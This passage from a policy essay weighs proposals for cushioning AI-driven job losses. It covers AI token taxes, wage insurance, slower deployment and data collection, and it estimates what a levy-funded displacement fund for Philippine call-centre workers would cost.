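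Several Democratic bills would tax the AI industry to pay for support. Representative Greg Casar introduced one in August 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, in response to the threat of mass unemployment (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would create an industry-funded AI Horizon Fund for training and a stronger safety net. Its supporters include the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Wyden has separately proposed taxing data centers.

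Rajan objects that it is hard to identify who is making unusually large profits from AI. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gains go to the companies that use it and their customers, and a tax on AI providers would miss them. A token tax is easier to collect, but it taxes a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses at the same rate as a bank that uses it to replace its clerks. Either tax would also take time to raise money, so in a sudden shock the government would have to borrow first, as Congress did in 2020.

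Slower deployment would reduce the shock rather than compensate workers for it. Rajan hopes for a rollout slow enough that workers can learn to use AI in their jobs, but concedes that critics are partly right that regulation could hurt innovation and help rival countries. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* argues for reserving some jobs for people, especially in care.

| Proposal | What the migrant cases add |
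|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Many returnees found work at much lower pay, which is the loss it covers, but none of the governments studied offered it |
| Automatic triggers | Strong evidence that families need money early, and that official counts miss people who never got a first job |
| Basic income | Very little: the payments were one-off or lasted only months |
| Taxes on AI | Nothing, because a reversal creates no new profits at home to tax |
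| Slower deployment | The wage formula implies smaller pay losses when employers have time to expand, but no government persuaded a destination to delay a closure by years |

Some proposals would cost little however AI affects jobs. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a policy brief from a research center, recommends collecting frequent data on AI use and job changes, preparing rapid-response plans, and exploring an assistance program that could expand as displacement grows. Roll Call reports that a bipartisan pair of senators also wants better data. Faster payment systems belong in this group because they help in any recession. The migrant cases indirectly support these proposals, since Cambodia's government had to design most of its help after people had begun to arrive.

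### Countries that lose the earnings and cannot tax the gains

All these proposals require a government that can tax the gains from AI or borrow cheaply. The Philippines would be much less able to do either, because most of the gains from automating its call centers would go to companies abroad. A tax on AI services sold in the Philippines would not apply to an American bank that replaced its agents in Manila with American software. An American token tax would help the Philippines only if Congress chose to send it some of the money.

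According to AI Frontiers, a widening gap between countries that produce AI and countries that only use it may lead to calls for international tax coordination, or for a fund that pays dividends to everyone worldwide. The payments to people who fled Iraq and Kuwait are a discouraging precedent for compensation across borders. The UN could order Iraq to pay because Iraq had lost a war, but nobody has comparable power over AI companies. Even with the UN's order, the payments took years.

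These countries could instead save while the work lasts. If the Philippine government put a 1% levy on the outsourcing industry's $40 billion of annual revenue, it would collect about $400 million a year for a fund. The fund could pay $250 a month for six months to each worker who lost a job. If a tenth of the industry's 1.89 million workers lost their jobs, the payments would cost about $280 million, less than one year's contributions. If half did, they would cost $1.4 billion, or three and a half years' contributions. A high levy could speed up the losses by making human agents more expensive relative to software, so the government would have to keep the rate low and start saving early.

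The closest precedent for a Philippine fund is the deferred pay of Malawi's miners, though employers there held each man's own wages, while the fund would pool the risk. Malawi's payouts reached families at once because the recruiting agency knew what each miner was owed. The Philippine fund would need a similar list of workers and their pay, which employers would keep up to date. The fund should also cover workers whose employers have suspended them without pay on "floating status".

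Countries without an outsourcing industry large enough to tax could more realistically pay cash through existing registers of poor households, as the World Bank proposed for Cambodia. The money would reach families quickly, but their displaced office workers are unlikely to be on a register of the poor, so governments would have to let people add themselves and do a simple check afterwards. Migrating elsewhere for work is a poor substitute, because most Filipinos and Indonesians who lost access to one destination did not find another. A country that expects to lose office work would do better to negotiate places abroad before its workers need them, and to match those places to the skills its workers already have.
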